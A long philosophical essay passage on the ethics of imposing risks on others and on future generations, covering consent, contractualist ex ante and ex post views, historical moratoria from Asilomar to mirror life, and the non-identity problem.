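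Compensation is even harder to arrange when the harm comes long after the act. Villagers who fall ill from a leaking waste store in the year 9000 will have no company to sue. We could set up a fund for them, but it would have to outlast every currency and state that might guarantee it. If a technology kills everyone, no one will be left to pay or receive compensation. Nozick was reluctant to forbid every risk that the actor could not afford to pay for, since so many ordinary acts carry one. For the largest risks, though, no one could keep a promise to pay, so we have to choose between forbidding the act and allowing it without compensation.

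### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), Hansson proposed starting from the person who bears the risk. He suggested that everyone has a prima facie right that others not expose them to a risk of harm, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. In his view, others may expose a person to a risk when two conditions hold, and not otherwise: the risk arises within a fair social system for sharing risks, and she herself gains from that system.

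This explains the bus case quite well, because I accept some danger from your travelling, you accept some from mine, and we both get to travel. The sender of the parcel offers the passengers nothing in exchange. The factory's neighbour also has a good complaint, because savings for ten million strangers don't benefit her. Her complaint would be weaker if everyone in her town lived near some hazard and shared in the income.

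The proposal is harder to apply when the benefits of a technology come before its harms. Imagine a reactor that supplies electricity for sixty years and leaves waste that stays dangerous for ten thousand. A woman born near the waste in the year 4000 gets none of the electricity and cannot impose a risk on us in exchange. A defender of the reactor could reply that the system includes more than the reactor, since the woman will inherit medicines, roads and knowledge from people who took risks to develop them, and will pass on benefits and dangers of her own.

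But if we define the system that widely, we can excuse almost anything, because even a technology that only harms her could be part of an inheritance that leaves her better off overall. It seems fairer to compare her inheritance with the reactor to her inheritance without it. The defender then has to show that sixty years of electricity left something that still benefits her. She also can't renegotiate a system that turns out to be unfair, as contemporaries can, because the people who got the electricity are dead.

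Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, offers a rule that does not depend on any exchange. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they could have foreseen. We cannot foresee what remote generations will want or what their technology will be able to repair, but we can be fairly sure that they will have bodies like ours. Ekeli concludes that it is prima facie immoral to impose a risk on them if it threatens their ability to meet their physical needs and there is a scientifically based account of how the harm would happen, even if nobody knows the exact probability. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school is reckless because he knows he could hit someone, even if he doesn't know how likely that is and hits no one.

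Nuclear waste meets both of Ekeli's conditions, but the pesticide in Groves's example does not, at least until somebody finds the residues. Ekeli suspects, however, that we have some duty of precaution even when we do not know what to look for. His rule identifies which risks need a justification but does not specify what would count as an adequate one.

### Consent and the veto

The most familiar justification for imposing a risk is that the person has agreed to it, as a patient agrees to surgery. In "Informed Consent Out of Context" (2006), Hansson argued that this model does not carry over to public projects. A patient who refuses an operation decides mainly for herself, but a resident who could veto a dam would decide for the whole valley. If every affected person has a veto, hardly any large project will go ahead. The people who would lose their homes in the next flood could also veto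 the decision not to build. But if the dam is built over the objections of a few residents, it does not have each person's consent.

Hansson also noted that patients usually accept or refuse options that someone else has prepared. People who live with a public project, by contrast, often want to help decide what the options are.

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale. If one country sprays reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, nobody anywhere can opt out. In "Consenting to Geoengineering" (2016), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong distinguished three kinds of consent. Explicit consent is saying yes. Implied consent is what we infer from a person's conduct, as when a passenger boards a bus. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Wong thought that most writers on the subject had assumed that consent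 meant explicit consent, and that the other two kinds should also be considered.

Implied consent does not seem to help much here. Boarding a bus counts as agreeing to its risks because the passenger could have stayed off, but nobody can stay out of the atmosphere. The mathematician Olle Häggström similarly complains that AI companies put at risk people who have no way to leave.

Collective consent, through a vote or representatives, is more practical than individual consent. It can give a government the authority to act, but people who were outvoted have still not agreed. It also leaves out foreigners and people not yet born, which is a problem under the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

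Hypothetical consent can include the unborn because it requires no one to do anything, but for the same reason it is hardly consent. Saying that future people would agree to a risk amounts to saying that it is reasonable from their point of view, and we need an independent argument for that. Whether they would agree also depends on how cautious we suppose them to be. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses an argument that we should choose cautiously for people whose attitudes to risk we do not know. Some people have concluded that this weakens the case for preventing human extinction, because humanity's survival carries serious risks of its own.

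The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel looked for conditions that could do some of the work of consent. He reasoned that laboratory tests never reveal everything about a new technology, so introducing it amounts to an experiment on society. In "An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology" (2016) he drew up sixteen conditions for such an experiment, based on the principles of medical ethics. Four of them take the place of individual consent:

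- The people involved receive information about the experiment.
- A democratically legitimate body approves it.
- The people involved can influence how it starts, runs and stops.
- They can withdraw.

Most of the other conditions limit the damage. The developers should contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can, expand the experiment gradually, watch the results and be able to stop. They should also protect vulnerable people, share the dangers and benefits fairly, and make any harm reversible or else compensate for it.

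A city that tries out driverless buses on two streets could meet most of Van de Poel's conditions. Nuclear waste meets fewer, because people in the year 4000 cannot withdraw from the experiment or influence how it began. A technology that might kill everyone meets almost none, because nobody could reverse that result or learn from it. The conditions are still useful in such cases because they show what a developer would have to change. A technology that developers can test on a small scale and switch off is much easier to justify than one that works only when deployed all at once.

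### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if it cannot be justified to each person affected. In the best-known version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. In one of his examples, a technician at a television station is trapped against live wires during a World Cup match, and we can free him only by interrupting the broadcast. Millions of viewers would each lose a little, but none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his, and contractualists do not add the viewers' complaints together.

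Contractualists disagree about what counts as a person's complaint when nobody knows who will suffer. The philosopher Johann Frick made the disagreement precise in 2015 with a case that *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines in detail. In the case, a virus will kill a million children unless we give them a vaccine, and we can produce only one of three possible vaccines.

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
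|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying | A 0.1 percent chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 whose names we know die | Certain death | Death |

If we judge ex ante, by each child's prospects before the vaccination, Vaccine 2 is the best and Vaccine 3 the worst. If we judge ex post, by how children could fare once the risk has resolved, Vaccine 1 is the best, and Vaccines 2 and 3 are roughly equal. About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, and although we do not know which, each of them will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg.

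Frick defended the ex ante view by considering one child at a time. Suppose that full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain. Vaccine 2 gives her a 99.9 percent chance of 10, an expected value of 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2 for her, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. If a child dies, we can honestly tell her parents that we did what was best for her when we had to choose.

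The ex post view has trouble justifying ordinary public health measures. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives the example of vaccinating a hundred million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, when the vaccine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each child. The vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand. But about a hundred children will die from it, and any one of them has a stronger complaint than a child who merely catches the disease, so a strict ex post contractualist has to forbid the vaccination. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles of this kind work only in unusual cases, and that they rule out all action when applied to the everyday conduct that causes most accidental harm.

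Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on what we happen not to know. Suppose a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of very thick glass, and you must choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the thick ones, splinters will permanently disfigure the 25 people inside, leaving each at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will spare her. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and anyone could be in any of them. Each hostage then has an expected level of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view now requires you to let him kill the person in the ordinary box, although only what you can see has changed. This sacrifices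 one life to prevent 25 fairly small harms, which is the kind of trade that contractualists wanted to avoid.

Frick accepts that the ex ante view should sometimes be overridden. Suppose we can either rescue a trapped miner or make the mine safer for 100 future workers, reducing each worker's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. Frick would rescue the miner, because no single worker has a claim as strong as his, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 workers, the safety work would save an average of twenty lives, and Frick would let the much greater loss of life override the contractualist answer. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist could do the same, letting the harm of a million paralysed legs override her principle.

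Neither view seems right as it stands, but Frick's argument from the single child is persuasive for risks like that of Vaccine 2. It requires everyone to face the same gamble, and Endörfer points out that routine activities such as driving put some people at more risk than others. The argument fails altogether for a technology whose benefits end before its dangers do. A vaccinated child gets protection along with the risk, but a villager in the year 9000 would get only the risk of a leak from the waste store, so nobody could tell her that the store was in her interest.

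### Risks that everyone shares

Under Vaccine 2 each child's luck is independent of the others', so some will almost certainly die and most will live. Other technologies could expose everyone to a single shared risk, so that either everyone dies or no one does. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that this difference matters greatly to contractualists. She is arguing against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in what we ought to do now. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, had argued for a similar conflict between longtermism and moral views like contractualism.

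Curran imagines a philanthropist called Arthur who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people. The country faces a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in it, and the research would halve that risk. On average, the research would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

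Judged ex ante, the patients have much the stronger claims, because each of them stands to gain almost a whole life, while each inhabitant of the country gains one chance in two million of avoiding death. Judged ex post, the answer depends on whether the inhabitants' risks are independent. If they are, the ex post view favours the research, which would save about 50 people, and Arthur could defend his choice by pointing to them, whoever they turned out to be. If the risk is shared, it will kill either all 100 million inhabitants or none, so the research would almost certainly save nobody. There are then 100 million possible complaints of death, but Curran discounts each to one two-millionth of its full strength, because the research reduces the chance of the harm by only that much. On this view, the patients' claims are stronger ex post as well.

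Some philosophers let claims add up only when they are similarly serious, so many lost limbs could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Curran thinks this does not justify the research either. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. Harry should cross to save the child, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. Curran argues that if a tiny risk of death does not excuse him, then complaints about such risks, however many, are too slight to weigh against the patients' deaths.

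This last step depends on discounting the complaints by the odds of harm before asking whether they are serious enough to count. If we asked first, the inhabitants' complaints would be about death, just as the patients' are, so we could add them up and the total would favor the research. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path over a remote island with one resident. It would shorten a great many journeys but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. Most people would allow it. But if we compare death with inconvenience before we look at the odds, the inconvenience never counts, and the flight path is forbidden however small the risk.

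Francis reaches the opposite conclusion from Curran. In his example, we can either save a hundred Texans who will otherwise die or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die together. He would protect New York, where the expected number of deaths is 800. He proposes that a person's claim should count for less when their chance of death is small, but should still count. This fits the common belief that a government should prepare for unlikely disasters. But Curran's island is a difficult case for any such proposal, because anyone defending the proposal needs to explain how the passengers' convenience can ever outweigh the islander's risk.

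Curran discusses the belief about disasters in a related chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. In one example, a volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. We could fund an engineering project to protect them or spend the same money to save one patient, Donald, in another city. Her argument seems to require us to save Donald, although the project would save 5,000 lives on average. She admits that this is hard for a contractualist to accept.

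She has two replies. The first is to judge a government's whole programme of protection against floods, earthquakes and volcanoes, which will almost certainly save somebody even if no single project is likely to. She acknowledges that a programme with only a 70 percent chance of saving anyone would still be hard to justify, and that a useless project could pass because it belonged to a good programme. Her second reply is that the odds are low for different reasons in the two cases. We know how to evacuate a city, and an evacuation plan will probably save lives if we wait long enough for an eruption. The odds of helping people in the very far future are low because we cannot reliably control what happens then, and waiting longer doesn't improve them.

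The second reply is better, but it also limits her conclusion. Some of what we do now affects people in the distant future quite predictably. A sound container for nuclear waste is more like an evacuation plan than a speculative attempt to steer the next hundred thousand years.

### The claims of people who may never exist

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, reached a conclusion close to Curran's using only the ex ante view. Its *If Contractualism, Then AMF* compares reducing the risk of extinction with giving to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that distributes bed nets. In one example, Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour, while 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the others would save two lives on average, while helping Amy would save half a life,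 but Amy probably has the stronger claim because her risk is far greater than anyone else's. Bed nets give some poor people a substantial benefit with high probability, so those people's claims resemble Amy's.

The analysis also argues that a possible person's claim to our help must be minute, because each possible person has only a minute chance of being born. Even one couple could have any of a great many different children.

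This argument seems to justify too much, because it would let us bury waste as carelessly as we liked. Somebody will be living near a waste store in the year 4000, unless humanity has died out or moved away, but the argument gives each of the countless people who might be that person at most a negligible claim that the store should not leak. Feinberg's case of the distant human shapes suggests the mistake, since we can know that someone will be hurt without knowing who. A contractualist could instead consider the claim of whoever lives near the store, which would be as strong as anyone's if a leak were likely.

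Rethink Priorities also concedes that if the risk of extinction from AI within the lifetimes of people alive today is high enough, and if we can reduce it by enough, then reducing it is better than distributing bed nets, even on a contractualist view. The argument against working to prevent extinction therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much we can reduce it, and in particular on the assumption that a typical effort reduces it by roughly one part in ten thousand.

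### Refusing to create a risk and paying to reduce one

Arthur did not cause the danger he could spend his money to reduce. Curran's argument covers only beneficence, our reasons for doing good to others, so it does not permit creating a small risk of catastrophe. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them. Ekeli's reckless driver does wrong even if he gives generously to road safety.

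A developer's restraint is also far more reliable than a donation. Arthur's donation can shift the odds only slightly, because the danger depends on what many other people do. A developer who decides not to launch a dangerous technology removes all the risk from that launch, at least if no rival launches it instead.

A tiny risk is still tiny when someone creates it, and the example of the planes over the island shows that we may sometimes impose one for convenience. In the invented case, the risk of killing everyone is much larger, 2 percent if we launch now and 1 percent if we launch in ten years, so waiting raises nearly everyone's chance of survival by about one percentage point. Suppose that the technology would cure a woman who will otherwise die within the decade. Launching now gives her a 98 percent chance of living. If we compare her claim with each other person's in turn, hers is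 by far the strongest. A contractualist who never adds claims together would therefore have to launch now, even though this would cause 80 million more expected deaths than waiting.

This conclusion is very hard to accept, and there are two ways to resist it. One is to allow different people's complaints to be added together in some cases. Harry must accept a one-in-a-million risk to save a child, but he may probably refuse a risk of one in a hundred. By Curran's own test, a complaint about a 1 percent risk of death is therefore serious enough to count against the patient's, and about 8 billion people would have that complaint. Whether their complaints outweigh the patients' claims depends on how many patients an early launch would save.

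The other way is to treat the woman's claim to be rescued differently from everyone else's claim not to be endangered. We do not usually let a doctor put bystanders in mortal danger to save a patient, even when each bystander's risk is much smaller than the patient's. If this is right, the others may demand that the developer wait. On Nozick's account, they might then owe the woman compensation for what she loses by the delay, but she is likely to die before the technology arrives, and no payment could make up for that.

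## When scientists and citizens held a technology back, 1975 to 2026

A person may be entitled to demand that a developer wait but have no way to enforce it. Still, researchers have sometimes stopped voluntarily, and other people have sometimes stopped them. Four well-known cases concern recombinant DNA, heritable genome editing, solar geoengineering and mirror life. The people who asked for restraint usually put their reasons in writing, so we can check how often they cited future generations.

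### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, and some feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread tumour-causing genes. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off the more dangerous experiments. They could not enforce the request, but researchers largely complied.

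The letter also called for an international meeting of "involved scientists" (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported agreement that most of the work should go ahead, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The safeguards were to be strictest at the beginning, and scientists would revise them as they learned more. A few kinds of experiment, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, were to wait until better containment existed. For most of the work, these safeguards replaced the pause after about seven months. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned them into official guidelines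 in June 1976.

Berg and colleagues wanted to protect laboratory workers, the public, and the animals and plants around them. They did not mention later generations, but the biochemist Erwin Chargaff did in a letter to *Science* in June 1976. He wrote that we cannot recall a new form of life once we have released it, and that the future would curse his generation for its war against nature. Most biologists did not share his view, and the guidelines did not reflect it.

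The main criticism of Asilomar is that scientists set the terms alone. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. Their careers also depended on what they decided. Hardly anyone else knew enough to raise the alarm, and the scientists interrupted their own work to do it, but that did not give them the authority to decide how much risk other people must accept.

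### The review board in Cambridge

The neighbours did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for the riskier experiments. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and the city council held public hearings in June and July 1976. Residents picketed with signs that read "No Recombination Without Representation". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, loathed Harvard and warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* records that he also asked the scientists to avoid jargon because most people in the room, including himself, were laypeople. The local newspaper Cambridge Day reports that when people asked whether there was zero risk, the scientists answered in probabilities, which was poorly received.

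The council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research*, an account from that year. Later accounts give six months. The halt outlasted the original three months, since Dalton writes in *DNA, Eventually* that Vellucci asked for another 90 days and got 30.

Meanwhile a citizens' board studied the question. The city manager chose residents with no experience of biological research, among them a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician. He explained in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had rejected a board made up of supporters and opponents of the research plus a few neutral citizens. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. It unanimously recommended that the research continue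 under safety rules adapted from the NIH guidelines.

The council wrote these rules into law in 1977, in the country's first local ordinance on genetic experiments. Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even he then voted for the ordinance.

The board took several months to reach nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, but its review let people who would live beside the laboratory examine the risk and attach conditions to it, which nobody at Asilomar could do on their behalf. The rules do not seem to have driven the technology away. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge, and the city's director of environmental health believes that clear local oversight attracted some of them, though having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped too.

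No known public health crisis has come from recombinant DNA research. This suggests that the worst fears were exaggerated, though the council could not have known that in 1976. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, thinks the scientists' willingness to stop made the public more afraid, because people took it as an admission that the work was dangerous.

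The dispute was about public health in Cambridge at the time. Nobody on the board represented future generations, and residents of neighbouring towns had no vote.

### Heritable genome editing

Descendants have been much more prominent in the argument over heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos to produce children who can pass the change on. An adult can consent to gene therapy for a blood disease, and a mistake normally affects only her. A mistake in an embryo may be passed to the child's children and grandchildren. The parents can consent only for their own child, and later descendants could not withdraw from the experiment. To learn whether the change was safe, doctors would have to keep examining people who had never joined a trial.

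One reply is that nobody consents to their genes. People with inherited diseases have children without asking their grandchildren, and few of us think this wrong. If the absence of consent were enough to condemn editing, it would condemn reproduction too. A better complaint is that the parents and doctors deliberately add a risk they can't justify to the people who will inherit it. Whether the risk is justified depends on how dangerous the change is, how much the descendants gain, and whether the parents have a safer way to have a healthy child. Often they do, because a clinic can test several embryos and implant one without the disease.

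In 1997, long before the technique worked, a European treaty called the Oviedo Convention banned interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants. *Anticipatory duties under the human right to science and international biomedical law* (2023) finds that states have an emerging duty to regulate risky genetic interventions with regard to the rights of future generations. It treats human rights law as a way to ensure that heritable editing respects people's rights if it becomes viable, and rejects the view that the law makes all such editing illegal. In 2015 a UNESCO bioethics panel asked for a halt to such editing until the public had debated it more widely, citing the dangers of passing changes to future generations and encouraging eugenics (UN News, 2015).

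In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. The girls did not carry the virus, and no one knew whether the procedure was safe, so he exposed them and their descendants to a risk for very little gain. He served three years in prison. Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, reports that he has since returned to gene editing research without the Chinese government's support.

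Gene editing specialists from seven countries responded in March 2019 by calling in *Nature* for a global moratorium on editing to produce children. The moratorium would not cover laboratory research. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* explains that countries would agree not to approve any pregnancy involving germline editing unless certain conditions were met, rather than ban the practice permanently. The director of the NIH supported the proposal, but other scientists opposed it, and no binding international agreement followed.

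In May 2025 three organisations close to the industry, including the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. ISCT (2025) argued that evidence of safety was too limited, that editing would be useful in few cases as other therapies improved, and that there was no worldwide ethical consensus. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* reports existing bans in the United States, across Europe and in many other countries. The statement's practical use is probably to guide countries without a ban and to discourage others from relaxing theirs.

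Six months later the same organisations repeated the call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), responding to news of commercial efforts to normalise the practice and to claims that the technology was ready. In June 2026 ISCT drew attention to a report that a newer editing method had fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) restated the case for waiting at least ten years, partly because unintended changes could affect future generations.

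A ten-year limit makes sense if the main worry is safety, which ten years of research might settle. But descendants will be no more able to consent in 2035 than they were in 2025, so anyone who thinks their consent is essential should be asking for a permanent ban.

### Solar geoengineering

Reflecting a little sunlight back into space would cool the planet while leaving the greenhouse gases in the air. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel that advises the UN Secretary-General, expects this could work relatively quickly but could also have many unintended consequences. Later generations would bear the burden of keeping it up, because reflective particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two and must be replaced for as long as the gases remain, possibly for centuries. If a war or a political collapse ended the spraying, most of the warming it had masked could return within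 a decade or two, far faster than people and ecosystems could adapt.

Some scientists nevertheless want to study the technique for the sake of future generations. They argue, roughly, that because governments are failing to cut emissions, our descendants may have to choose between climate catastrophe and geoengineering. On this view, geoengineering would be the lesser evil, but our descendants can choose it only if we start the research now. Stephen Gardiner replied to this argument in a 2010 paper, "Is 'Arming the Future' with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?"

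He argued that we would be creating the emergency ourselves, and that people who put others in terrible danger owe them more than a research programme. If we really expect catastrophe, we should also be helping our descendants adapt and setting aside money to compensate them. He also argued that we should not always choose the lesser evil, because some choices are so terrible that they would blight the life of whoever made them. He suspected that the argument was popular because research is cheap and lets the present generation feel responsible while it goes on emitting.

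These points are strong objections to treating research as a substitute for cutting emissions, but they are less convincing against doing both. Future generations would have a grievance if we failed to cut emissions, but they would still rather have the research to help them cope. Gardiner concluded only that this argument fails to justify research, not that all research is wrong.

Harvard researchers made the best-known attempt at an outdoor experiment, but it never took place. They planned to fly a balloon from northern Sweden in June 2021 to test their equipment, without releasing any particles. A later flight would have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Sámi people of the Nordic countries and Russia, joined Swedish environmental groups in writing to the project's advisers. They complained that nobody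 had consulted the Sámi. They also argued that the technology could have catastrophic consequences, including if it were stopped suddenly, and could weaken efforts to end carbon emissions.

The project's own advisory committee then recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, cancelled the flight. Harvard gave up the experiment in March 2024. Two kilograms of dust would have hurt no one, but the objectors wanted to stop the experiment because of what they thought it would lead to. Supporters of the research could answer that cancelling it left everyone, including later generations, knowing less about whether the technology is dangerous.

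In January 2022 a group of scholars led by the political scientist Frank Biermann proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would refuse to deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. The group argued that no existing institution could govern deployment fairly for as long as it would have to continue. More than 60 scientists signed a rival letter in 2023 in favour of research. African environment ministers backed non-use that year, but no agreement is in force.

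### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, though some biologists used to consider making one an exciting goal. In *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, DeMarco quotes one of them recalling a 2018 workshop where none of the 80 or 90 specialists thought it was a bad idea.

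In December 2024 thirty-eight scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror life, warned that mirror bacteria could evade the natural defences of humans, animals and plants and do irreversible harm (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They wanted useful research on individual mirror molecules to continue.

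This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the stronger versions of the precautionary principle do. Cass Sunstein's objection that such rules forbid every option is weak here, because forgoing mirror bacteria does not appear to endanger anyone. Gardiner's conditions for strict precaution also fit unusually well, especially the condition that there is little to gain. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few foreseeable benefits beyond curiosity and technical ambition, because chemists could probably make the useful molecules in other ways.

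Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman wrote in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025) that they knew of no researchers still pursuing mirror bacteria. They saw a chance to avoid what happened with nuclear weapons, when negotiations began only after the first bombs had been dropped. They also warned that some scientists have an interest in protecting their own lines of research, and argued that civil society groups, ethicists and others should help write the rules. Some advocates of restraint are now raising the old criticism of Asilomar themselves.

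Official action came more slowly. In February 2026 The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that a biosecurity expert was disappointed there had been no immediate moratorium. It noted that Britain's main public research funder had only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to develop rules.

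The firmest step so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, which bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded work will require further legislation. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by the hosts of a scientific meeting in Singapore in September 2026, reports that no binding global prohibition exists yet. Scientists also disagree about how early in the research a ban should begin, because some of the same methods lead to useful medicines.

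Adamala and colleagues based their warning on harm to existing life and did not appeal to the claims of people not yet born. Irreversible damage to the world's ecosystems would be worse for our descendants than for us, but people can oppose a danger that also threatens everyone alive without settling the difficult question of what we owe future generations.

### Survivorship and weak commercial pressure

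These cases refute the claim that nobody ever holds back a promising technology. We cannot infer from them how often restraint works, because people remember them largely for the restraint. A fair estimate would need a list of all the technologies that somebody tried to restrain, including failed attempts that nobody wrote about. As Matthijs Maas's point about abandoned weapons shows, we also forget technologies that people quietly gave up, which can lead us to underestimate how often restraint works.

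Even a famous moratorium may be followed less strictly than its reputation suggests. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes several troubling episodes from the decade after Asilomar. In 1980, for example, an American doctor treated patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. The halt on mirror life has not yet faced a real test. Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that making a mirror organism would take at least ten years, so the absence of one in 2026 is no evidence that their warning worked. Researchers who had been paid to pursue the goal gave it up, which is better evidence.

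Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a 2026 opinion article, lists five conditions that made such restraint possible. The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, the community was small, no state had staked its competitive position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to change their minds. The article suggests that all five were necessary, but one case is too little evidence for that. The history of recombinant DNA also counts against it, because Nobel laureates in 1976 disagreed about whether the research was dangerous at all, and work still stopped for a time.

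The condition about money is harder to dismiss. Berg and colleagues could say in 1975 that their technique had no practical application yet, so a pause delayed their work and perhaps lost them some prestige, but no company lost revenue. The NIH guidelines bound only researchers who depended on public money, and fifty years later the American ban on funding mirror organisms doesn't bind privately funded researchers either. Private money has now begun to reach two of the other technologies. In autumn 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced about 30 million dollars to develop embryo editing, and another company, Stardust, raised 60 million for solar geoengineering.

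## Can people be wronged by a choice that also decides who is born? 1978 to today

A decision large enough to affect life in three hundred years also affects who will be alive then. If we had decided differently, the people who suffer from the decision would never have existed. In the late 1970s philosophers noticed that, for this reason, a reckless technology often would not leave future generations worse off than they would otherwise have been. People who ask for restraint on behalf of those generations usually assume that it would.

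Thomas Schwartz, an American political theorist, published the argument in his 1978 essay "Obligations to Posterity". Gregory Kavka followed with "The Paradox of Future Individuals" in 1982. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit named it the non-identity problem and gave it the form that people still argue about.

### How a policy changes who is born

Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm, and neither kind of cell lives long. Kavka called this the precariousness of existence. Parfit relied on a claim that hardly anyone disputes: you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of the time when they did. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

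1. A large policy, such as a switch to nuclear power, changes the details of people's lives. They take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times.
2. Children conceived at different times are different people. They go on to have children of their own, so the differences spread with each generation.
3. After about three centuries, nobody in the community would have existed under the alternative policy.
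4. Suppose the policy leaves these people badly off, but with lives that are still worth living. Having such a life is not worse for them than never existing.
5. The policy is therefore worse for none of them.

The third step is more plausible than it sounds. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which ended television broadcasts an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. He also asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

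One might answer that the policy harms a society, which would exist either way, even if all its members were different. But Schwartz, as Carter explains in *Can We Harm Future People?* (2001), saw no ethical reason to prefer a policy that is better for a society but no better for any person in it. Carter adds that the argument also applies to benefits. If we clean up a river for the people of 2400, we benefit none of them, because without the clean-up other people would be living there.

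In Kavka's best-known case, a couple signs a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man who wants a slave, in return for $50,000. The child's life is hard but worth living, and if the couple had refused, they would almost certainly have had a different child or none. What they do is outrageous, but it is difficult to say that it is worse for the child.

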